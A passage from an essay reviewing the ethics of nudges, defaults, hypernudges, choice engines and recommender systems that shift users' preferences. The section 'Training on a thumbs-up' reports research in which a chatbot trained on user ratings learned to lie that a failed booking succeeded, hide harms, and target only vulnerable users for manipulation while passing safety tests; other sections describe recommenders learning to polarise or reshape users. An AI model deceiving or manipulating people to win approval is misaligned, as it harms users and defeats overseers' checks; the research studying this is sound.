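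The encyclopedia is more critical of the argument from inevitability. In its example, Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. He sees a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. The comparison is harsh on employers, who usually mean their staff well, but it does show that the inevitability of having some default isn't enough to justify a particular one, because its purpose and likely effects also matter.

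Another worry is that nudges typically work better when people are unaware of them, as Luc Bovens observed in *The Ethics of Nudge* (2008). He distinguishes two kinds of openness. A government can announce that it uses a certain type of nudge, or it can ensure that people can recognise each nudge when they encounter it. A government could announce a programme of subliminal television messages, for example, and viewers would still be unable to spot them. The second kind of openness is more demanding than Thaler and Sunstein's publicity principle.

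Neil Levy argues in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019) that well-designed nudges present reasons to mental mechanisms whose function is to respond to reasons of that kind. A default can work this way if a busy worker takes it as advice from an employer who knows about pensions. Levy therefore rejects the assumption, common on both sides of the debate, that such nudges bypass reasoning.

A blog post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre gives an example that tests Levy's view. You can get a friend to save more by showing her how compound interest works or by changing the default on her savings form. According to the post, only the explanation addresses her as a thinking being. Levy has an answer if the friend sees the default and treats it as a recommendation, but not if she never looks at the form, because then no reason, however good, has reached her.

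His defence also depends on the advice being sound, which it wasn't if the employer chose 3 per cent because it was cheap. The defence has the same weakness when applied to autoplay, because a clip that starts by itself is evidence of what keeps people watching, which is of little use to someone who wants to be asleep by eleven.

### Telling people about the default

If nudges work only when hidden, disclosing them should weaken them. Researchers have tested this with defaults. Scott Halpern and colleagues (2013), in *Default Options in Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals for End-of-Life Care*, gave 132 seriously ill patients a form to record the care they wanted near death. One version had comfort already ticked as the goal, one had extending life ticked, and one had nothing ticked.

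| Option already ticked | Patients who chose comfort |
|---|---|
| Comfort | 77% |
| None | 61% |
| Extending life | 43% |

The researchers later told patients about the defaults and let them change their answers. Almost none did.

That disclosure came after the choice, when people may just have wanted to finish the form. George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) addressed this in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, using a hypothetical version of the same decision. They told some participants about the default before they filled in the form and others afterwards. Participants could then revise their answers. The default still affected people's choices, even among those warned beforehand.

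*Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which Hendrik Bruns and colleagues asked participants how much of a real €10 payment they would give towards reducing carbon emissions. For some, the default was €8. The researchers told one group that the default might influence them, another what it was for, and a third both. The default raised contributions, and none of the disclosures significantly changed its effect.

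In *‘Fear of the Light’?*, Bruns, Fillon and colleagues combined 19 studies that compared transparent nudges with opaque ones. They found no difference in effectiveness, whether the experiments took place online, in a laboratory or in the field. The evidence is limited because a few research teams produced much of it, most of the experiments tested defaults online with little at stake, and hardly any took place in the field. Publication bias might also have affected the result.

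Even so, premise 4 can't be right in general, because defaults seem to work about as well on people who know about them. A better version would be that companies can modify behaviour whether or not people are aware of it. Some techniques do need secrecy, such as the small print in the free trial, but Zuboff can't assume that a company is hiding something whenever it changes what people do.

Most of the nudges in these experiments served health, the environment or some other good cause, so participants who learned the purpose had little reason to resist. People might respond differently to a platform that announced, "We play the next clip automatically because we earn more if you stay." The results also don't settle the dispute between Levy and his opponents. People may follow a disclosed default because they take it as advice, or because they still can't be bothered to change it.

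Governments apparently lose little by explaining what they are doing, so they now have a weaker excuse for secrecy. But the same evidence suggests that disclosure does little to protect people at the moment of choice. If a warning does not weaken the effect of a default, a notice that reads "this feed is ranked to hold your attention" may well not weaken the effect of the feed either. Disclosure is more useful earlier, when citizens or employees can still object to the policy and get it changed.

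### Manipulation without intentions

Most accounts of manipulation assume that the manipulator acts intentionally. Klenk describes a case where this may not hold, in which website software tests several designs and automatically keeps whichever sells most. The winner might be a "roach motel", a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel. The site's owner asked only for a design that sold well, and may never have looked at the one the software chose.

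Carroll and colleagues break the question into four parts and apply them to automated systems:

- **Incentives.** A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase the reward it gets in training.
- **Intent.** A system intends an influence if its behaviour reflects something like planning how that influence will serve its objective. One possible test is to change the conditions and see whether it adapts so as to keep its hold on people.
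- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm.** One proposal is that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it.

They stop short of combining these into a definition, because each part raises a problem. A system may have an incentive that it never acts on. Nobody agrees on how to measure intent in software, but a definition that ignores intent would include accidents, such as a feed showing a harmful post once while trying out posts at random. Judgements of harm depend on people's values and on a guess about how someone would have changed anyway. Condemning all deliberate influence is not the answer either, since a program that chooses the order of maths exercises is meant to change what students believe.

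Carroll and colleagues think that covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, because they see influence that a person knows about as persuasion if the person assents to it and coercion if not. Zaire's case fits neither category. She knows about the baby adverts and doesn't welcome them, but nobody is forcing her to do anything.

Klenk avoids the problem of intent by asking what function a design serves. YouTube's "watch next" suggestions appear because their function is to keep people watching, not because they show viewers reasons to watch a particular video. They therefore count as manipulative in his sense, whatever the engineers intended and even though the software has no intentions.

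Klenk also separates manipulating from being manipulated. He asks readers to imagine that Iago turns out to be a cyborg. Whatever was wrong with Othello's beliefs would still be wrong. He therefore holds that a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it, whether the injustice came from a person or a machine. This account focuses on the victim, but nobody can use it to identify manipulation without a theory of what people are owed.

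Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, also defines manipulation by its effects rather than by intent. He argues that what AI systems write should meet stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to one another, and counts it as manipulative if it leads people away from choices they would endorse under better conditions for thinking. This test is easier to apply to a chatbot than a test of intent, but if Sugden is right about preferences, people may often have no settled choice that a chatbot could lead them away from.

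Even if only beings with intentions can manipulate people, the company that runs an algorithm could still be to blame. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator needs only the aim of getting someone to do something, together with recklessness about how. A firm that sets its software to raise engagement and never checks how the software does it fits that description. Companies also tend to find out eventually what their software is doing. Once X knew how angry replies were affecting people's feeds, leaving the ranking weights unchanged would have been a deliberate choice.

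Klenk's account therefore gives Zuboff's argument a better fourth premise, namely that companies choose their methods by how well they change behaviour, without regard to whether those methods give people reasons. This builds on the "radical indifference" that Zuboff already sees in these companies. The disclosure experiments undermine her original premise but not this one. A feed that ranks posts by predicted reactions fits the new premise closely, though less so where the score includes survey answers or penalties for low-quality news.

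That alone doesn't establish her conclusion, because people can be manipulated and still keep their self-determination. The encyclopedia describes Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her from returning. Persuading her would have been better, but he has helped her stick to her own decision.

### The three cases

Most of the accounts do not count the pension default as manipulation if the employer explains it and workers can easily opt out. Klenk's account is the exception, because it counts the default as manipulation if the employer chose automatic enrolment because it works, without caring whether it showed workers why saving is a good idea. Such manipulation may still be permissible.

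In the bedtime case, the woman can see autoplay working and knows roughly why it is there, so hidden influence explains little of what went wrong. Noggle's later account explains more, because she makes the mistake of watching against her own better judgement, and the company running the feed profits from that mistake.

The activist's case is the most difficult. Suppose her feed showed her accurate reports and good arguments because they held her attention. The feed would then be in the same position as Gorin's politician, and would clearly count as manipulative only on Klenk's account. But that account concerns how the feed chose the clips, and it leaves open whether her convictions are her own.

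| Account | Pension default | Missed bedtime | New activist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No, if staff can easily find out how it works | Partly: autoplay is obvious, the ranking isn't | Yes, if she couldn't easily learn why she saw so much politics |
| Bypassing or subverting reason | Yes, if it relies on inertia; no, if she takes it as advice | Partly: she still knows that she should stop | No, if she weighed good arguments; yes, if one-sided clips distorted her judgement |
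| Trickery or mistake (Noggle) | No, unless the rate misleads her | Yes, on his later account | Only if the clips gave her false beliefs or misplaced anger |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Yes, if the employer cared only that it worked | Yes | Yes, even if the arguments were good |
| Disrespect for reflective choice (Sunstein) | No, if the employer is open and leaving is easy | Perhaps: she can stop, but autoplay removes a natural moment to decide | Only if the feed used trickery |

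## Steering fitted to one person

The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, gave that name to steering that is fitted to one person by data and updated continuously. A feed, for example, can give each user a different arrangement and change it with every click, while a cafeteria counter or a pension form is usually the same for everyone.

### How a hypernudge works

The woman who wants to be asleep by eleven can illustrate the process, with invented details.

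1. Software searches the records of millions of users for patterns that no human would spot. It might find that people who have just watched two cooking clips late at night rarely stop if a rescued dog comes next.
2. The feed fits the display to her. She has just watched two cooking clips and it is 10.50, so the dog goes to the top.
3. Her response updates the display. If she watches to the end, more animals follow. If she skips the dog, the feed tries something else at once.
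4. Everyone's responses update the design. If dogs are losing their appeal across the country, the software stops favouring them. The company also keeps the data, which it can use for other purposes such as choosing advertisements.

Yeung compares a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances. The app responds to each driver and calculates a new route if he ignores an instruction. Google Maps is a more comforting example than the feed because the driver chose the destination.

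A cafeteria manager who puts the salad in front of the lasagne also steers people, but everyone in the queue sees the same counter. A customer who wants lasagne only has to reach past the salad once. A journalist could photograph the layout, and a staff committee could argue about it. But each user of a feed sees an arrangement that nobody else sees, and it may be gone in a minute. When Yeung wrote, the average Facebook user looked at about 300 of the 1,500 posts available each day, and the company typically changed its ranking software two or three times a week.

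A fixed layout doesn't guarantee that the manager has good motives. He could still put the items with the highest profit margin first, but his customers would have a fair chance of noticing.

### Why clicking "accept" is not enough

Yeung thinks companies can't defend hypernudging as legitimate by saying that their users agreed to it. Hardly anyone reads privacy policies, and she cites an estimate that reading them would take a person 244 hours a year. Even a careful reader would struggle to judge the risk, because harm can build up across hundreds of services that each look harmless. Companies often collect data before they know what they will do with it, so they couldn't honestly state the purpose in a notice. A notice detailed enough to be accurate would also overwhelm people, while a short one would leave out what they need to know.

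People are unsure how much privacy matters to them, so the defaults and page design of a consent screen strongly affect what they accept. A company can therefore design the screen to nudge people into consenting to further nudges.

Yeung also argues that letting a company process one's data is different from agreeing to be deceived. If Facebook arranged its feeds to favour certain political candidates, users wouldn't have consented to this by accepting a notice that the ranking served the company's commercial success. A notice that named the political aim might be enough for consent from users who read it and stayed, but few would read it.

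These are good arguments against treating a click as consent, but they don't show that nobody can consent to continuous, personal steering. A driver who types an address into a navigation app has agreed to be guided, and his consent hardly depends on a privacy policy, because he set the goal and can tell whether he is getting there. Yeung also relies on Bovens's view that nudges work best when people are unaware of them. The disclosure experiments have since weakened that view, at least for defaults.

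She also blames liberal political theory, which in her view offers little basis for objecting once a company has told users what it is doing and they have agreed. The legal scholar John Danaher (2017), in *Algocracy as Hypernudging*, shares most of her worries but suspects that liberal theory can deal with them. Raz's theory of autonomy supports him, since it is a liberal theory that already requires independence from manipulation, which clicking "agree" can't guarantee.

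### A new kind of nudge, or many old ones?

The economist Stuart Mills (2022), in *Finding the 'nudge' in hypernudge*, argues that a hypernudge is a system of nudges that changes over time and in response to feedback, not a new kind of nudge. Fitting a message to a person doesn't require much technology. In one American programme, a short script that read the status of each student's application for college aid was enough. Students who hadn't started got a text telling them to begin, those who were halfway through got one telling them to finish, and those who had finished got a reminder to prepare their other documents. Ordinary nudges can be hidden too, so Mills thinks hypernudges differ from them in how quickly they update and the range of data they use.

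How a nudge is defined affects what critics should examine. Thaler and Sunstein say that a nudge must be easy and cheap to avoid. Every clip in a feed passes that test because the user can swipe it away, but the feed as a whole may fail because another clip follows immediately. Mills points out that a speed hump, by contrast, doesn't follow the driver down the road. Often the only way to escape a hypernudge is to leave the service, and someone who leaves a social network may lose touch with friends.

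Suppose that each clip shown after eleven has a 5 per cent chance of drawing the woman into another half-hour of watching. If she tries to flick past 20 of them, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one draws her in is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The true figure might well be lower, because people get bored. Still, the small average effect of a single nudge is a poor guide to the effect of a system that can nudge someone repeatedly.

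Mills describes two other burdens on users. One is understanding the system. Sliders that let people adjust the ranking would help, but if a formula has 100 variables and users get five sliders, the company still chooses which five variables they can adjust. The other is being experimented on, because the software has to learn what works by trying things that may not suit the person. TikTok periodically shows users videos they may not like to learn more about their tastes, and Google Maps has reportedly sent drivers by slower routes to gather data on poorly mapped roads.

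### Does fitting add power?

Yeung calls hypernudges extraordinarily powerful, but she doesn't test them against ordinary ones. The best-known evidence comes from advertising. For *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Sandra Matz and colleagues ran Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. Advertisers couldn't select users by personality, so the researchers selected them by "likes" that earlier data had linked to personality traits. For a beauty retailer, they wrote lively advertisements for extraverts and quieter ones for introverts, then showed both kinds to both groups. Women who saw an advertisement matched to their presumed personality were about one and a half times as likely to buy something as women who saw a mismatched one.

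The difference is large in relative terms, but very few people bought anything. The beauty campaign reached 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 people. Matching raised sales from roughly 10 buyers per 100,000 people to 15. An advertiser might be pleased with that increase, but it is far from controlling what people buy.

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson (2018) replied in a letter to the journal that the study wasn't a true experiment. The researchers chose the groups, but Facebook's delivery system chose which members of each group saw which advertisement, and it favours people it predicts will respond. The women who saw the matched version may have been keener shoppers to begin with, which makes the effect of the researchers' matching hard to separate from that of Facebook's own personalisation. Matz and colleagues answered that this was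 highly unlikely to explain their results. They may be right, since the delivery system would have had to favour the matched version in both groups. But that was possible, and researchers normally use random assignment to rule it out.

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues randomly assigned 900 Americans to short online debates against either another person or GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The debates covered set questions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received a few facts about the participant, including age, gender, education and political affiliation. With those facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64 per cent of the cases where the two differed. This is equivalent to 81 per cent higher odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent, with a confidence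 interval of 26 to 161 per cent. Without the facts, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than a human.

The result suggests that a little personal information helps a model argue, though the study mainly compared GPT-4 with human opponents, not its two versions with each other. The researchers also assigned the sides and measured opinions straight after a debate of about ten minutes. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) made a more direct comparison in *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models*, showing 8,587 people political messages from GPT-4, some tailored to the reader. The messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones were no more persuasive than the rest. Much larger trials of chatbots have since found only small gains from tailoring.

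Data may help more in deciding *whom* to nudge. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Susan Athey, Niall Keleher and Jann Spiess, 2025) analysed an experiment in which more than 53,000 college students got reminders to renew their financial aid. In one year, reminding everyone raised early applications by 6.4 percentage points, from 37 per cent. The economists estimated that reminding only a well-chosen half would have achieved about three-quarters of that gain. The best students to remind were those with a middling likelihood of applying, while those least likely to apply were a poor choice. Predicting what people will do therefore does not show who can be influenced, which was also a problem for Zuboff's second premise.

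None of these trials tested Yeung's full loop. They tailored a message once, or over ten minutes, while a feed can adjust to someone for years. Their modest results don't justify the phrase "extraordinarily powerful", but they can't rule out that feeds are that powerful.

### The case for choice engines

Personal data can also be used to steer people in ways that benefit them. Sunstein (2012) argues in *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules* that defaults should increasingly fit the individual. Sunstein (2024) extends the idea in *Brave New World?* to what he calls *choice engines*, tools that use information about a person to recommend what to choose. Some of these tools would also set a default.

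He starts by arguing that averages can hide harm. Home energy reports save people money on average, but some households would pay not to receive them. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people who don't have self-control problems than on those who do. One British pension plan set an unusually high default contribution of 12 per cent of pay. A year later, only about a quarter of employees were still contributing at that rate, and those on lower incomes, who could probably least afford it, were more likely to have stayed.

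Maya and Joe are imaginary savers who will never change their default contribution rate. Maya has expensive credit-card debt, so her best rate is 4 per cent. Joe is 55 and has saved very little, so his is 12 per cent. In this example, the yearly harm from a wrong rate is £10 times the square of the error in percentage points, so large errors matter far more than small ones.

| Default | Harm to Maya | Harm to Joe | Total |
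|---|---|---|---|
| 8% for both | £160 | £160 | £320 |
| Fitted correctly: 4% and 12% | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Fitted slightly wrong: 5% and 11% | £10 | £10 | £20 |
| Fitted the wrong way round: 12% and 4% | £640 | £640 | £1,280 |
| 12% for both | £640 | £0 | £640 |

When both people contribute 8 per cent, their average contribution equals the average of their best rates, so someone who checked only the average would miss that the default suits neither of them. Fitting the default to each person removes nearly all the harm, even with small mistakes, but an engine that relies on a few crude cues could do worse than giving everyone the same default.

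An employer could make Maya and Joe choose for themselves instead. That respects their differences, but it takes time, and people who don't understand pensions may choose badly. Sunstein quotes the economist Esther Duflo, who says the rich already have many decisions made for them, usually to their benefit, while the poor are responsible for everything. A personalised default would give more people that help, and they could still opt out.

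An engine could also correct for impatience. Sunstein cites a study in which car buyers gave a dollar of future fuel costs only as much weight as 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. The engine could show buyers each car's full cost over several years and label some cars good, better and best, with the rest a click away.

The bedtime case may be the most attractive use of personalised steering. The data that a feed uses to keep the woman up could also be used to detect when she is about to break her own rule. If she had entered her bedtime, the feed could offer shorter clips after half past ten and stop at eleven, with a button to continue. This would be a hypernudge, since it would be personal and constantly updated, but it would help her act on her second-order preference.

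### Who sets the goal?

Somebody has to tell the engine what counts as a better choice. Sunstein's standard is still what people would choose if they were well informed and unbiased. The Cosmos Institute essay objects that the engine would then decide what counts as a bias. Suppose Maya has no debts but saves little because she wants to travel while she is young. An engine might class that as impatience when it is what she values. Sunstein also allows engines to consider harm to others, for instance by pricing a car's carbon emissions at $100 a ton, and the buyer may not share that goal.

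He replies that designers can ask people what they care about and show the rankings with and without the carbon price. An engine can also rule out many bad pension plans without identifying the best one for someone. This works well for high fees, since hardly anyone wants to pay more for the same fund, but it doesn't settle whether Maya should travel. Designers also can't blame the software for its answer. Mills and Sætra (2022) argue in *The autonomous choice architect* that humans remain responsible for such influence even when machines arrange the options.

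### Losing practice

The Cosmos Institute worries that guidance can weaken people's judgement even when it leaves them free to opt out. This worry applies even to choice engines that work perfectly, because judgement needs use. Its essay cites an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48 per cent higher on practice work, then 17 per cent lower on an exam without it. A version of the software that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss, so the harm depends on how the software is designed.

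Sunstein concedes that personalised defaults don't help people to learn, and he prefers active choice where learning matters. New Rambler Review's *Affording Choice* notes that he also concedes that a default based on past choices gives people more of what they already chose. The reviewer thinks Sunstein concedes too much, because designers could build variety into the defaults and because people are worse at choosing than he assumes.

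How much practice people lose depends on the decision. Most people choose a pension contribution a few times in their lives, so they get little practice at it anyway. They decide what to read, watch and believe every day, and these choices do more to form their judgement. Sunstein's case is therefore strongest for rare, technical decisions and weakest for the choices a feed makes.

### When a seller runs the engine

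Information about people's weaknesses is just as useful for exploiting them. When Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a guide to manipulating people into buying an expensive car, it listed ten techniques, with remarks about ethics before and after. Sellers can also manipulate people without AI. In 2010 the US Federal Reserve stopped banks from charging certain overdraft fees unless customers signed up for overdraft cover, and Sunstein describes how banks then tried to persuade them to do so. One bank's form presented signing up as keeping the account "working the same" and declining as a change. Large numbers of customers signed up.

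Sunstein wants the law to ban hidden fees and, where they are easy to identify, "dominated" options, which are worse than another option in some way and better in none. He still maintains in *Liberal AI* (2026) that choice engines can preserve autonomy, though he also says illiberal AI already exists.

These safeguards would stop a pension provider from selling the same fund at a higher fee. If the provider earns a percentage of people's savings, the safeguards would do less to stop it from putting both Maya and Joe on 12 per cent. That rate isn't dominated, because it is right for Joe. To show that it is wrong for Maya, a regulator would need to know about her debts, the sort of personal information the provider used to set the rate.

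## Why an optimising system may change what people want

A feed might change what its users want without anyone having decided that it should, whereas a pension provider that puts Maya on the wrong rate has made a decision that a regulator could question. The feed's engineers only need to give the software a target, such as viewing time, and a method for learning which choices raise it. If people with certain tastes watch more, the software can raise viewing time by cultivating those tastes in its users.

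### How converting a user can pay

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents a user's preferences as a vector, or list of numbers. Every item the system could show also has a vector, and the user's score for an item is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. For example, a user might have the vector (3, 1), where the first number is her taste for cookery and the second her taste for politics. A cookery clip, (1, 0), then scores 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3, and a political clip, (0, 1), scores 1.

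The clips she watches can change her vector. Suppose she is the woman in the changed-taste case, before she became an activist. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that each political clip adds 2 to her taste for politics and that cookery clips change nothing. Five cookery clips score 3 each, for a total of 15. Five political clips score 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, for a total of 25.

A *myopic* system, which maximises engagement with the next item only, shows her cookery, which scores 3, rather than politics, which scores 1. Her vector stays the same, so the system shows cookery again, and she never becomes interested in politics. A *long-horizon* system, which maximises total engagement over many items, starts with politics. It scores 2 points less on the first clip but gains more than that later, because by the fifth clip she is much easier to engage.

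A system can learn to change users' tastes without anyone programming it to do so. Engineers usually build long-horizon systems with reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and comes to repeat those that lead to the most reward. The program needs no concept of a preference. It can learn to open sessions with politics because, over thousands of users, those sessions turn out longer. Carroll and colleagues suggest that some tastes might lead to more reward than others because a platform may have more material to suit them, or because people may hold them more strongly.

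Recommenders that rank posts by the predicted chance of a like or reply are closer to the myopic kind. But teams at YouTube, Meta and elsewhere have worked on reinforcement learning for recommendation, with significant gains in performance.

### Making users predictable

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in 2019 that software built to satisfy people's future preferences would influence those preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike pointed out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that the problem can arise even if the only target is to predict clicks accurately. A recommender can get better results by improving its predictions or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues regard the second method as a form of cheating in news recommendation.

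A site's user base can change because people develop new interests or because some of them leave. An outlet that publishes inflammatory stories might drive away moderate readers. Its software would then predict the remaining readers' clicks more accurately, although nobody's preferences had shifted. Anyone who compares a site's users at two points in time has to rule out this explanation before concluding that the site changed their preferences.

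Krueger and colleagues also explain why a system might never act on such an incentive. It may never receive data linking today's recommendation to next month's clicks. The link may also be too hard to learn, or the system may find easier ways to raise its score. The arithmetic about cookery and politics therefore shows why a feed might convert people, but it is not evidence that any particular feed does.

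Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) named this problem and modelled its causes in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. Users with different interests can make identical clicks, so the model includes a variable for interests that the records don't capture. Recommendations can change those interests, which affect later clicks. A causal path therefore runs from what the system shows, through the user's interests, to the system's reward.

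In a simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, a standard reinforcement-learning program consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations. Later recommendations that matched the users' new views succeeded more reliably. The simulation based users' opinion changes on a known cause of such changes on social media, but it was far smaller than a real platform.

### Why short-sighted systems are not safe either

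An obvious remedy is to keep recommenders myopic, so that they have no incentive to invest in future rewards, but Krueger and colleagues found that this is hard to guarantee. In a simple game they built, a program chooses at each step whether to invest, which loses half a point immediately and earns a full point at the next step. They set the program to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should never have invested, and with basic learning methods it hardly ever did.

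The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many copies of the program side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the programs began to invest, even though the researchers hadn't changed what counted as a good score. A program that had invested on the previous step was receiving the benefit when the loop compared scores, so the loop tended to copy programs that invested. Programs trained with Q-learning, another common method, kept investing in three of five runs even without an outer loop.

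A company that tests several versions of a feed for weeks and keeps whichever retains the most users is running an outer optimisation loop. Even if each version optimises only for the next click, this selection could favour the version that changes people most.

The researchers saw a similar effect in a toy news recommender, which they designed so that seeing a topic at the top of the page always increased a user's interest in it. The outer loop made predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further, and after a few hundred steps the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. Rotating the programs among separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from the later effects of its own actions, largely solved the problem in the game but not in the news recommender.

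Myopia also has drawbacks. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of clickbait, which wins the next click but erodes the user's trust in the site. A myopic system will keep serving clickbait, while a system with a longer horizon can detect the loss of trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon might also allow the system to discover addictive patterns that take many steps to establish.

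### Training on a thumbs-up

A chatbot can learn to manipulate people within a single reply if its training depends on their approval. Companies have good reasons to train on users' ratings, which cost nothing to collect and help them build a product that people use more. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of such training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the chatbot on the conversations with the best and worst ratings.

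In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users tended to rate it lower when it admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and it learned to leave out the drawbacks. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement. The chatbot gave only one reply in each of those conversations, so it could learn this behaviour without optimising over a long horizon.

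The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users vulnerable in this way. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes, while it behaved properly with everyone else. A company that checked 100 random conversations would have a 13 per cent chance of seeing no vulnerable user.

The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing in safety training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

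The experiment made vulnerability easy to detect, because the descriptions of vulnerable users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. It is also better evidence of manipulation than of preference shift, because telling a user who already wants a drink that he deserves one encourages an existing desire. But the chatbot and the long-horizon feed are both scored by the people they influence, so both can raise their scores by influencing those people.

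### Bob's two selves

To prevent such influence, engineers would need a target that takes account of changing preferences. Carroll and colleagues examined what that target could be in their 2024 paper. Their main example is Bob, whom a system can either leave alone or expose to conspiracy theories. Exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and leaving him alone turns him back. The two Bobs score the system's actions very differently:

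| | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | +100 |

Over five steps that begin with the original Bob, the totals depend on whose scores count:

| What the system does | Bob's judgement at each moment | Original Bob's judgement | Converted Bob's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone every time | 5 × 10 = 50 | 50 | −500 |
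| Shows the content every time | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 | −500 | 500 |

If Bob rates each step by his preferences at the time, converting him scores 250 points more over five steps than not converting him, although the original Bob would rate those five steps at −500. Over one or two steps, the initial loss is too large for conversion to come out ahead, but over three or more, conversion scores higher.

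Even if the original Bob objected more strongly, converting him would eventually produce a higher total score. If he scored exposure at −1,000, it would do so from the thirteenth step. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases in which a person has two possible selves and can't change back. If the average score per step after conversion is higher than any the system could achieve without it, conversion always produces a higher total over a long enough horizon.

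Researchers usually model such problems as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the system, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a fixed reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues' *dynamic reward Markov decision process* adds a set of "cognitive states" that the person can be in, each with its own reward function. The system's actions can change the person's cognitive state as well as the world. Bob's momentary total is the sum over all steps of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), where s is the state of the world, a is the action and θₜ is Bob's cognitive state at step t. The original Bob's total uses θ₀, his first cognitive state, at every step.

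Adding up the momentary scores assumes that 100 points from the converted Bob are worth as much as 100 from the original. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could establish this. If the original Bob could give his objection more weight until it outweighed the later gains, the converted Bob could raise his own scores in response, and this could continue indefinitely.

They also show that the scores can't determine what the system should do. A digital trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on the sofa. She hates the nudge when tired but is glad of it when energised. Many people would nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, even though the two Dianas have exactly the same scores as the two Bobs.

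One reason may be that a "cognitive state" covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Bob probably rates conspiracy videos highly because he now believes them, though he may want to know the truth as much as ever. Diana's trainer hasn't led her to believe anything false.

### Which self should the system serve?

Serving only the original Bob can keep him from changing his mind, though it looks safer because the system would seem to leave him alone. His "original" preferences are only the ones he had when the system learned them. If he was already a conspiracy theorist by then, the system would keep showing him the videos and would draw him back if he drifted away from the theories. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking him every month what he wants wouldn't necessarily help, since the converted Bob would keep asking for more of the videos.

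Serving the first self can also make a later self miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition gets him writing. He comes to hate the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still uses his earlier scores.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each has a serious weakness:

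| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks preferences in, and makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts reward | That of the selves the person would have had without the system | Still pushes Derek into poetry |
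| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, about the next step only | Serves clickbait, and keeps a converted Bob converted |
| Privileged reward | That of one self the designers select | Designers must know which self is right |
| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability | That of every self the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

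Recommenders that use reinforcement learning come closest to real-time reward, because people click on what they want at the time. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is closer to final reward, because people rate a reply after it has affected them.

The last objective in the table permits a policy only if every possible self would rate it at least as highly as inaction. The original Bob rates a single exposure to conspiracy theories 110 points lower than being left alone, so the system must do nothing. It must also leave Diana on the sofa. Kanwal and Tran expect this rule would often lead to inaction in practice. It is also unclear what inaction would mean for a feed, which has to show posts in some order.

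Carroll and colleagues leave open the possibility of helping people whose preferences change. Friends do this all the time, usually in acceptable ways, without a theory of which self's preferences should count. Designers may be able to judge what influence is acceptable from an AI tutor or fitness trainer, because its purpose is fairly clear. A general feed is harder to judge because it can influence someone's hobbies, travel plans and party loyalties at once.

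### Penalising unnatural shifts

A company could at least predict how a new recommender would change people before releasing it. The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues sets out a method:

1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders showed users and which items the users picked.
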